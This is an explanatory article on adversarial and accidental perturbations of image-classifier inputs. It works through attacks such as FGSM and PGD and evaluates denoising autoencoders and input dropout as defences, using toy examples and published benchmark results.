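# Denoising autoencoders and input dropout as defences against perturbed inputs

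## What can go wrong with an input, and what are the two defences?

A neural network that classifies ordinary images well can fail on an image that differs from them only slightly. The difference may be accidental, such as a dead element in a camera sensor, or deliberate, made by someone who wants the network to fail. Researchers have tried denoising autoencoders and input dropout as defences. A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that learns to output the clean input when it receives a corrupted copy. Input dropout is a way of training a classifier that sets randomly chosen input values, such as the pixels of an image, to zero, with a new random choice for each training example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

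### Pixels, classifiers and gradients

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey image of h by w pixels as hw brightness values between 0 and 1; a colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Three public collections of labelled images supply most of the experiments:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers.
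- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship, frog and truck.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A classifier turns the list into one probability per class, and its label is the class with the highest probability. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and adjusts them to reduce the loss. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number per pixel, or per colour value in a colour image. Each number measures how fast the loss rises as the pixel brightens while the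 weights stay fixed.

A four-pixel image is enough to see the arithmetic. Its left column is bright (0.8 above 0.7) and its right column is dark (0.2 above 0.3). A toy classifier computes

score = 2 × top left − top right + bottom left − 2 × bottom right − 0.8

and outputs "bright on the left" when the score is positive. The score here is 0.7. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns it into a probability of 0.67, which makes the loss 0.40. The gradient with respect to the four pixels, in the order of the formula, is (−0.66, 0.33, −0.33, 0.66). Brightening the top-left pixel lowers the loss, and brightening the bottom-right pixel raises it just as fast.

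### Accidents and attacks

An input can lose pixel values, as when a dead sensor element gives 0 whatever light falls on it. Values can also shift. Poor light adds grain to a photograph, and blur pulls each pixel towards the average of its neighbours. These are corruptions rather than attacks, because nobody chose them to cause an error. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) treats handling noisy and distorted inputs as a separate requirement from resisting attacks. It describes a standard test for such inputs, ImageNet-C, which has 75 corruptions drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital processing.

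An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such examples in deep networks by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. With changes too faint to see, they got AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, to label unrelated photographs "ostrich". On MNIST, the choice of change mattered much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images also misled networks with different settings or training data, so an attacker may not need a copy of the network under attack.

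Searching for inputs that make a system fail is useful even when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a search for the worst case might find one.

### The size of a change

An attacker with no limit could swap the whole picture, so a test states a perturbation budget. L0 counts the pixels that change. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change at each pixel, add up, take the root. L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels change. Applied to the four-pixel image:

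| Change | New pixel values | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead top-left pixel | 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.9 (wrong) |
| Random noise of ±0.15 | 0.65, 0.05, 0.85, 0.45 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.4 (right) |
| Chosen change of ±0.15 | 0.65, 0.35, 0.55, 0.45 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.2 (wrong) |

The dead pixel is the smallest change by L0 but the largest by the other two measures, so a result under one budget may not hold under another. The noise and the chosen change are the same size by all three measures and differ only in which pixels are raised and which are lowered. Of the 16 ways to add or subtract 0.15 at each of four pixels, exactly one flips the label.

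On CIFAR-10 the common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. MNIST budgets are much higher, up to 0.25 or 0.3, because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank and a moderate change leaves the digit readable. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which limits how large a budget can usefully be. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails under a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under a realistic one too.

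### One step or many

The chosen change in the table comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

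Here x is the image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. For the four-pixel image, the signs are (−, +, −, +), and ε = 0.15 gives the bottom row of the table.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explain that such small steps do so much damage because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear classifier with n pixels and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by ε × m × n. In the toy example, the shift is 0.15 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.9, enough to push a score of 0.7 below zero. With more pixels, the shift grows while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. One MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

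Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and works out the gradient again after each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) ]

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a thorough attacker restarts it from several. On the toy classifier, PGD does no better than FGSM, because the signs of a linear classifier's gradient are the same everywhere. Three steps of 0.05 take the score from 0.7 to 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, which FGSM reached in one step, and the projection undoes a fourth. In a deep network the signs vary from place to place, so recomputing the gradient at each step helps. Against a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

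A defence can look better than it is because the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, since some defences stop it almost completely by gradient masking. The gradient near the image then points in a useless direction, but other methods can still find adversarial examples. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, the accuracy measured under it is an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack. A common remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The paper counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

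### What the attacker knows

Suppose a defence D cleans each image before a classifier f labels it. An oblivious attacker ignores D, crafts a perturbed image x′ to raise the loss of f(x′), and then submits x′ to the whole system. An adaptive attacker raises the loss of f(D(x′)) instead, and so looks for changes that survive the cleaning or that the cleaning makes worse. Input dropout used only in training alters the classifier's weights and adds no separate step to bypass. In that case, an oblivious attacker works from a copy of the classifier trained without input dropout, while an adaptive attacker uses gradients from the defended network itself.

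Carlini and colleagues call the oblivious case "zero-knowledge" and regard resistance to it as a bare minimum that is not evidence of resistance to stronger attacks. Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) calls the same case "preprocessor-blind" and ranks it as the weakest attack on its list.

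Accuracy can be much lower when the attacker knows about the defence, even if the defence is as plain as JPEG compression, which throws away fine detail. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on images of web pages of the kind an AI agent reads. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression (the oblivious score) and 8.3% when the attacker did (the adaptive score). Some drop was to be expected, because the adaptive score is the worst result over several attacks, including the oblivious one. But the uncertainty ranges, 28.3 to 51.7% and 1.7 to 16.7%, do not overlap.

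A defence can pass an adaptive evaluation and still be vulnerable. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence needs an attack built for it.

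### Two accuracies and a yardstick

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Either measure can mislead on its own. A system with high clean accuracy can still fail completely under attack, which is why *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) treats test accuracy alone as insufficient. A classifier that outputs "7" for every digit loses no accuracy when attacked, but it is right only about 10% of the time. Some defences raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and do little harm.

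A usable claim about a defence includes the model's accuracy, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, and what the attacker knows about the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy against changes within an L-infinity distance of 0.031, when the attacker has full access to the model.

The usual yardstick for other defences is adversarial training: attack the network while it trains, and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem within a problem,

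min over weights θ of the average, over training examples, of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even the attacked image gets its correct label. The choice of attack matters a good deal. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way with large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples instead. This produced the hardened CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

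Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, still call adversarial training the predominant defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares models published from 2018 to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model.

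### Restoring pixels or doing without them

Denoising autoencoders and input dropout also train on damaged images, but the damage is random and doesn't depend on the gradient with respect to the input. Input dropout sets randomly chosen pixels to zero, as did the denoising autoencoder of 2008. This corruption is called masking noise. The two methods differ in what the network has to produce. Suppose the mask removes the top-left pixel of the four-pixel image and leaves (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3). The denoising autoencoder must output (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3), which it can do only by learning from many images which values tend to appear next to a 0.7. It is then placed in front of a classifier, which can stay unchanged. With input dropout, the classifier itself receives (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) and must output "bright on the left" from the remaining pixels, without having to restore the missing value.

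## How does a denoising autoencoder learn to remove corruption?

Training a denoising autoencoder requires clean images and a way to damage them, but no labels. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced the method under this name in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008). Networks with several layers were hard to train at the time, and they wanted to find good starting weights for each layer before training on labels, rather than to clean images. They reasoned that the structure of an image depends on many pixels together, so a network that has captured this structure should recover it when some pixels are missing, much as people recognise a partly hidden object.

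The training procedure predates the name "denoising autoencoder". In 1987, Yann LeCun's doctoral thesis and a paper by Gallinari, LeCun and others described networks that restored binary patterns after a random share of the bits had flipped. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, call the 1987 model and training procedure very similar to their own. LeCun was instead asking how many patterns such a network could store and correctly recall.

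### One round of training

Let x be a clean image, written as d numbers between 0 and 1. In the 2008 version, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Corrupt. Choose a share ν of the pixels at random and set them to 0. Call the result x̃.
2. Encode. Compute y = s(Wx̃ + b), where W is a grid of weights, b is a list of offsets (biases) and s is the logistic function, applied to each number separately. The result y is a list of d′ numbers, one for each hidden unit.
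3. Decode. Compute z = s(W′y + b′), which has d numbers again and is the network's reconstruction of the image.
4. Compare z with the clean x.
5. Update. Take a small gradient step on W, b, W′ and b′ to lower the loss.

When the same image comes up again, it gets a new random corruption. The comparison in step 4 can use either of two losses:

squared error = Σ (xₖ − zₖ)²

cross-entropy = −Σ [ xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ) ]

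Both sums run over the pixels. Cross-entropy treats each output as the probability that the pixel is fully bright, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more than squared error does. If a pixel should be 1 and the output is 0.01, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. Vincent and colleagues used cross-entropy for their near-binary digit images. For inputs that can take any value, they used squared error and left out the decoder's logistic function so that the outputs could also take any value.

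Suppose that a network with a single hidden unit trains on the four-pixel image (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3). The encoder and decoder weights both start at (1, −1, 1, −1), the biases start at 0, and the mask removes the top-left pixel. The encoder receives (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) and computes y = s(0.2) = 0.55. The decoder outputs (0.63, 0.37, 0.63, 0.37), which has a squared error of 0.064 against the clean image. One gradient step of size 1 on all the weights and biases changes the output to (0.66, 0.34, 0.65, 0.35) and lowers the error to 0.043. The encoder weight on the top-left pixel does not change, because a pixel of 0 adds nothing to the sum. In this round, the network can improve its value for the missing pixel only through the other three pixels and the biases.

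### Why the network cannot just copy

An ordinary autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder as a denoising one, but it receives the clean image and must reproduce it. If it has at least as many hidden units as pixels, it can do this perfectly by copying every value, and it then learns nothing about images. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, a hidden layer smaller than the input.

Corruption makes copying the input a bad strategy, whatever the size of the hidden layer. A network that returned (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) unchanged would have a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, ten times that of the untrained network above. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², copying gives an average squared error of σ² per pixel. Vincent and colleagues could therefore use large hidden layers, and for most of their tasks the best networks had more hidden units than pixels, typically about 2,000 for images of 784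 pixels.

When little of the input is missing, the network can still copy in a subtler way. Vincent and colleagues imagine an input whose values come in identical pairs. If training hides only one value at a time, the network can fill each gap by copying the other value in the pair and ignore everything else. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical too. If training hides a quarter of the pixels at once, a missing pixel's matching neighbour is also missing about a quarter of the time, and the network then has to use pixels farther away.

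Their plots of the learned weights fit this account. Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights make a small picture. After training on MNIST with no corruption, most of the pictures looked like random grey patches. With 25% and then 50% of the pixels masked, more and more of them showed pen strokes and parts of digits, such as loops.

### Three kinds of noise

The 2010 paper compared three corruptions, applied here to the same four pixels:

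| Noise | Rule | One possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Set a random share ν of the pixels to 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper | Set a random share ν of the pixels to 0 or 1, by coin flip | 1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 |
| Gaussian | Add to every pixel a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ | 0.91, 0.13, 0.64, 0.38 |

Each type of noise trains the network for a different task. Masking noise leaves every non-zero value correct, so the network only has to work out which zeros replaced something brighter. On MNIST, where 0 is the blank background, masking can erase ink but not add it, so the network is trained to fill gaps in strokes but not to remove stray specks. Salt-and-pepper noise produces both specks and gaps, so any 0 or 1 may be corrupted. Gaussian noise alters every pixel, usually by a moderate amount, so the network has no untouched values to work from.

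With masking and salt-and-pepper noise, most of the image is intact, and much of the loss may come from pixels that needed no repair. Vincent and colleagues tried giving the damaged pixels more weight. In squared-error form the loss becomes

α × (error summed over damaged pixels) + β × (error summed over intact pixels)

The training loss can weight errors on damaged pixels by α and errors on intact pixels by β. Researchers have tested β at half of α and β = 0, which ignores the intact pixels. This weighting is possible because the trainer damaged the image and recorded which pixels changed. The network isn't given this record, so it can't tell a masked pixel from one that was already dark.

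### The best output is an average

Different clean images can turn into the same corrupted one, and the network has to give a single output for all of them. Suppose that the training images include (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3), and that the first is three times as common. Masking the top-left pixel turns both into (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3). If the network outputs v for that pixel, its average squared error there is

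0.75 × (0.8 − v)² + 0.25 × (0.4 − v)²

The expected squared error is 0.04 at v = 0.8, the value in the more common image. It reaches its minimum of 0.03 at v = 0.7, the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is not the correct value for either image.

The same holds in general. For any set of possible clean values, the average squared error of an output v equals the variance of those values plus (v − their mean)². The network has no influence over the variance, so the best it can do is to output the mean. The best denoiser, written r\*, is therefore

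r\*(x̃) = the average of the clean images that could have produced x̃, each weighted by the probability that it did

Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same average. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove the squared-error result for Gaussian noise, where the average takes the form

r\*(x̃) = E[ p(x̃ − ε) · (x̃ − ε) ] / E[ p(x̃ − ε) ]

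Here ε is the noise, E is the average over all the values the noise could take, and p is the density of clean data, meaning how common images are around a given point. The formula is a weighted average of every clean image x̃ − ε that could have produced x̃, with more weight on common images and likely noise. A larger σ brings in clean images farther from x̃. The theorem describes the best possible function, which a real network, with limited size and data, only approximates.

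The best denoiser outputs an average of the possible original images, which may not itself look like a real image. If a damaged digit is equally likely to have been a 3 or an 8, the denoiser makes the strokes that distinguish them half-bright.

### Moving uphill towards the data

With Gaussian noise, the average has a second form, which describes the direction and length of the correction. Let q(x̃) be the density of noisy images. It is a sum of bell curves, one centred on each clean image x and weighted by how common x is. The gradient of one such curve with respect to x̃ is the curve itself times (x − x̃)/σ². Adding up over the clean images and dividing by q gives

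∇ log q(x̃) = ( r\*(x̃) − x̃ ) / σ²

which rearranges to

r\*(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇ log q(x̃)

The best denoiser moves a noisy image in the direction in which the density of noisy images, q, increases fastest. The gradient of log q is called the score, and the length of the move is the noise variance times the magnitude of the score.

According to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013), Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that minimising the squared denoising error is a form of score matching, an existing method of fitting a model to the gradient of a log density. His proof covered networks of a particular form. Alain and Bengio extended the result to any network flexible enough to represent the best denoiser, but their version uses the clean density p instead of the blurred density q, so it is exact only as the noise level σ goes to 0. They called the need for this limit "troubling".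 At any noise level large enough to be useful, the denoiser follows the gradient of q, which can differ greatly from that of p.

Training can find this gradient even though nobody can write down q for real images. It uses the target (x − x̃)/σ², which can be computed from each pair of images. The loss for this target differs from the loss for the true gradient of log q only by an amount that doesn't depend on the network, so the same weights minimise both. Lecture notes from the University of Washington work through the algebra. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, use this objective too.

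Almost every list of 784 pixel values looks like static. The lists that look like digits lie close to a thin, curved surface called a manifold. Random corruption nearly always pushes an image off this surface, and denoising pushes it back. In the technical report that preceded the 2008 paper, Vincent and colleagues say that the denoiser should learn to take bigger steps from points farther from the surface.

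Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They then plotted the correction r(x) − x as an arrow at points across the plane. The arrows pointed to the nearest stretch of the spiral and shrank almost to nothing on it. They also shrank halfway between two arms of the spiral, where they switch direction from one arm to the other, so a small correction does not prove that an input was clean. Alain and Bengio trained the network several times and kept the two most attractive plots, so the figure is better taken as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

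### Two points on a line

The best denoiser for real images has no simple formula, but for very simple data it does. Suppose the data are a single number that is either −1 or +1, equally often, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, a noisy value x̃ came from +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x̃/s²)). Weighting +1 by that probability and −1 by the remainder gives

r\*(x̃) = tanh( x̃ / s² )

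where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and is steepest at 0.

| Noisy input | Output for s = 0.5 | Output for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.83 | −0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.76 |

When s = 0.5, an input of 0.3 has a 92% chance of having come from +1, and the denoiser moves it most of the way there. When s = 1, the chance is only 65%, and the denoiser outputs 0.29, which is slightly farther from +1 than the input was. The gradient form explains why. At s = 1 the two bell curves merge into one hump with its top at 0, so moving uphill means moving towards 0, although no clean value lies there. The denoiser for this heavier noise also distorts clean inputs, turning +1 into 0.76.

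The slope of the denoiser is the factor by which it multiplies a small change in its input. For s = 0.5, the slope at +1 is about 0.005. Lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output by less than 0.001, so the denoiser removes almost all of the change. Midway between the data points, the slope is 4, and moving the input from 0.05 to −0.05 moves the output from 0.20 to −0.20. The rule that the denoiser takes bigger steps from farther away also fails near the midpoint. The correction grows from 0.20 at an input of 0.8 to 0.53 at 0.3, but it is only 0.15 at 0.05 because the two data points pull the output in opposite directions.

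Whether denoising helps a classifier depends on where the classifier's boundary is. If the boundary is at 0, denoising changes no labels, since tanh never changes the sign of its input. If the boundary is instead at 0.5, too close to the +1 data, a push of just over 0.5 is enough to give a clean +1 the wrong label. With the s = 0.5 denoiser in front, the output drops below 0.5 only when the input drops below 0.14, which in effect moves the boundary closer to the midpoint. The push then has to exceed 0.86, while the margin for the −1 data shrinks from 1.5 to 1.14.

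The denoiser can't correct an input that has already crossed the midpoint. With s = 0.5, random noise pushes a +1 below 0 about 2.3% of the time, and the best denoiser then moves it closer to −1, for example from −0.3 to −0.83. This denoiser is still the best on average because such crossings are rare under the noise it was trained on, but they need not be rare when somebody chooses the change.

### What the 2008 benchmark measured

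Vincent and colleagues tested the method as a way to prepare a classifier. They trained one denoising autoencoder on the images and kept its encoder. They then ran clean images through that encoder, trained a second denoising autoencoder on the results, and repeated the process for a third. They stacked the three encoders to form the first layers of a classifier, added an output layer, and trained the whole network on labelled, uncorrupted images. The finished classifier did not include the decoders, which turn a hidden representation back into an image.

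The benchmark made MNIST harder by rotating the digits, filling the background with random pixels or patches of photographs, or combining rotation with photographic backgrounds. Each version had 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. A deep belief network, the main alternative at the time, also trains layer by layer without labels, but by a different method.

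| Digits | Ordinary autoencoders | Deep belief network | Denoising autoencoders | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.46 | 3.11 | 2.80 | 10% |
| Rotated | 10.30 | 10.30 | 10.29 | 10% |
| Random background | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.38 | 40% |
| Photographic background | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 | 25% |
| Rotated, photographic background | 51.93 | 47.39 | 44.49 | 25% |

The comparison with ordinary autoencoders is the most informative, because an ordinary autoencoder is a denoising autoencoder with none of the input masked. Training on corrupted inputs cut the error from 23.00% to 16.68% on images with photographic backgrounds and made no difference on rotated digits. Denoising autoencoders also had lower errors on the benchmark's two rectangle tasks. On its third simple-shape task, telling convex shapes from non-convex ones, their error was 19.06%, compared with 18.41% for ordinary autoencoders,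 a difference within the margin of error.

These figures measure generalisation, the ability to classify new images of a familiar kind, rather than resistance to perturbed inputs. Vincent and colleagues corrupted images only while pretraining each layer. The labelled images were clean, and so were the test images, in the sense that they came from the same source as the training images. This applies even to the digits on random backgrounds, which look corrupted, because the classifier had trained on 10,000 others like them. The last phase of training adjusted every layer using only clean images, and nothing in it rewarded the network for keeping any tolerance of missing pixels it had picked up earlier.

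Vincent and colleagues repeated the benchmark in 2010 with a wider search over settings. The error on rotated digits fell to 9.53%, this time clearly better than ordinary autoencoders, and the error on rotated digits with photographic backgrounds fell to 43.76%. On the full MNIST set, with 50,000 training images, denoising autoencoders had an error of 1.28% and ordinary autoencoders 1.40%, a difference within the margin of error.

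The type of noise also affected the error rate. On plain, rotated and random-background digits, masking noise gave errors of 2.84%, 9.53% and 10.30%. Salt-and-pepper noise with extra weight on the damaged pixels gave 2.48%, 8.76% and 8.52%, the best of the denoising variants on all three. Gaussian noise did better than masking on the first two but worse on random backgrounds, with 11.73%. The deep belief network did better than every denoising variant on random backgrounds, with 6.73%. Vincent and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which suits backgrounds made of independent random pixels.

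In the 2010 paper, Vincent and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from restoring the clean image or simply from exposure to noise. Using the same three kinds of digits, they masked pixels without training the models to restore the clean image. They tried this with a support vector machine (a classifier that isn't a neural network) and with ordinary autoencoders, masking either in pretraining only or in both pretraining and training on labels. The last of these includes what is now called input dropout. Masking helped a little in some cases and did harm in others, while denoising pretraining did significantly better over a wide range of noise levels. This suggests that the clean target contributed more than the noise did to learning features that transfer to a classifier. The experiment doesn't show whether denoising or input dropout is the better defence, because it too measured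 errors on ordinary test images.

The denoising layers learned useful features without labels. A linear classifier misclassified 43.47% of rotated digits when given the raw pixels, but only 10.00% when given the output of the third denoising layer. In networks of the same shape with random weights, performance got worse with each layer.

### Where the training does not reach

Unlike in these experiments, a denoiser placed in front of a classifier has to return a usable image however the input was corrupted. But it has been trained only on the kinds of corruption its trainer chose.

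One restriction is the kind of noise used in training. With masking noise, which sets pixels to zero, a network can fit the training data perfectly by keeping every non-zero pixel and filling in zeros where the surrounding pixels indicate a missing value. This rule fails on (0.65, 0.35, 0.55, 0.45), the four-pixel image after a chosen change of ±0.15, which the toy classifier got wrong. No pixel is zero, so the rule returns the image unchanged and the classifier is still wrong. A real network will not follow the rule exactly, but its training did not teach it to correct changes to non-zero pixels.

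A denoiser's output also depends on the noise level it was trained for. In the two-point example, the denoiser for s = 1 turned an input of 0.3 into 0.29, while the denoiser for s = 0.5 turned it into 0.83. Each is the best possible denoiser only at its own noise level. With many pixels, a fixed noise level produces noise of nearly the same total size every time. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of 784 pixels has an L2 length of about 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, and the length nearly always falls between 7.8 and 9.0. Training only at that level therefore includes almost no lightly damaged images, or clean ones, which the denoiser should leave unchanged.

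Training with too little noise can also make a denoiser unreliable far from the data. Alain and Bengio show a denoiser that worked close to its spiral-shaped data but made wild corrections farther out, some of them to places with no data, because the training noise was so weak that hardly any training examples landed there. Stronger noise usually fixed this in their experiments, but it also made the denoiser learn a blurred version of the data, so the trainer has to balance coverage against detail.

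The loss doesn't use labels, and it sums squared errors over all pixels without giving more weight to those that decide the class. Getting 12 pixels of an MNIST digit completely wrong adds 12 to the loss, about the same as being off by 0.12 at all 784. Yet 12 pixels may be enough to close the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

Vincent and colleagues saw something like this when they ran MNIST digits up through a stack trained with salt-and-pepper noise and generated new images back down from the top layer. This is a harsher test than ordinary denoising because generation involves random choices at every layer. Most of the results were convincing digits. The network restored a missing hole in the loop of a 6 and straightened the upper stroke of a 7. It also sometimes broke open the loop of an 8, leaving a clean digit that looked like a 3.

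## What does dropping pixels during training change in a classifier?

Because input dropout leaves the image damaged, the classifier's own weights have to adapt to the missing pixels.

### The random mask

Let p be the drop rate, the probability that any given pixel disappears. For each training image, the trainer draws a random multiplier for every pixel:

mᵢ = 0 with probability p

mᵢ = 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p

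During training, pixel dropout multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by an independent random number mᵢ, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise, and the classifier receives the product mᵢxᵢ. Because mᵢ averages 1, the average input at every pixel is its true value.

At a drop probability of p = 0.2, dropout multiplies the remaining pixels by 1.25. If the four-pixel image (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) loses its top-left pixel, the classifier receives (0, 0.25, 0.875, 0.375). For the full image, the pixels contribute 1.5 to the toy classifier's score and a constant subtracts 0.8, which gives 0.7. Rescaling keeps the average score at 0.7 when pixels are dropped. Without it, the pixels' average contribution would fall to 80% of 1.5, or 1.2, and the average score would fall to 0.4.

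Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout in a slightly different form, leaving the kept values unscaled during training and shrinking the weights afterwards. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe both versions and call them equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights. Popular software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow usually rescales during training, according to Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*. Papers also differ in notation. Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a value, so their "p = 0.8" is a drop rate of 20%.

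### Pixels, hidden units and predictions

Hinton and colleagues mainly dropped hidden units, half of them at a time, to reduce overfitting, which is when a network fits its training images closely but does worse on new ones. In their account, hidden units become co-adapted, meaning that one unit is useful only because particular others correct its mistakes. Dropping those others at random forces the unit to be useful by itself. The first-layer features of their MNIST networks fit this account, since they looked like pen strokes with dropout but were hard to interpret without it.

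Dropping pixels trains the classifier on damaged images, and each dropped pixel affects every hidden unit connected to it. Dropping a hidden unit removes one learned feature but leaves the input image whole, so it doesn't train the classifier on damaged inputs. Many networks use both methods.

Each mask in training picks out a smaller network that shares its weights with all the others, and the pixels of an MNIST image alone allow 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks. Prediction normally uses a single pass with no mask, which approximates the average of all these networks. Srivastava and colleagues tested this approximation on MNIST by averaging predictions over many randomly masked passes. It took about 50 masked passes to match the single unmasked one, and further passes improved the result by well under one standard deviation. Keeping masks on at prediction time is a separate defence, which relies on making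 the output unpredictable to an attacker.

### What the first experiments found

The 2012 MNIST results separate the effect of dropping pixels from that of dropping hidden units:

| Network | Hidden units dropped | Pixels dropped | Errors on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result for a standard network | none | none | 160 |
| With dropout | 50% | none | about 130 |
| With dropout | 50% | 20% | about 110 |

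Hinton and colleagues combined dropout with a cap on the size of the weights entering each hidden unit, so the fall from 160 to 130 errors isn't due to dropout alone. Dropping pixels as well removed about 20 more errors, or 0.2 percentage points. The researchers found this gap across several network sizes, so it is less likely to be luck than a gap that small between a single pair of networks.

Srivastava and colleagues used the same two drop rates on MNIST and reduced the error from 1.60% to 1.35%. Changing the type of hidden unit, capping the weights and using much larger layers eventually lowered it to 0.95%. On one fixed network, the error was 1.35% with the cap alone, 1.25% with dropout and an ordinary weight penalty, and 1.05% with dropout and the cap. None of these figures isolates the effect of dropping pixels.

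The best drop rate for inputs is usually well below the 50% common for hidden units. Srivastava and colleagues give 20% as typical for image patches and speech, and dropped only 10% of the input values on CIFAR-10. Training with dropout typically took two to three times as long. With only 100 or 500 MNIST training images, dropout brought no improvement because the network could memorise them despite the noise.

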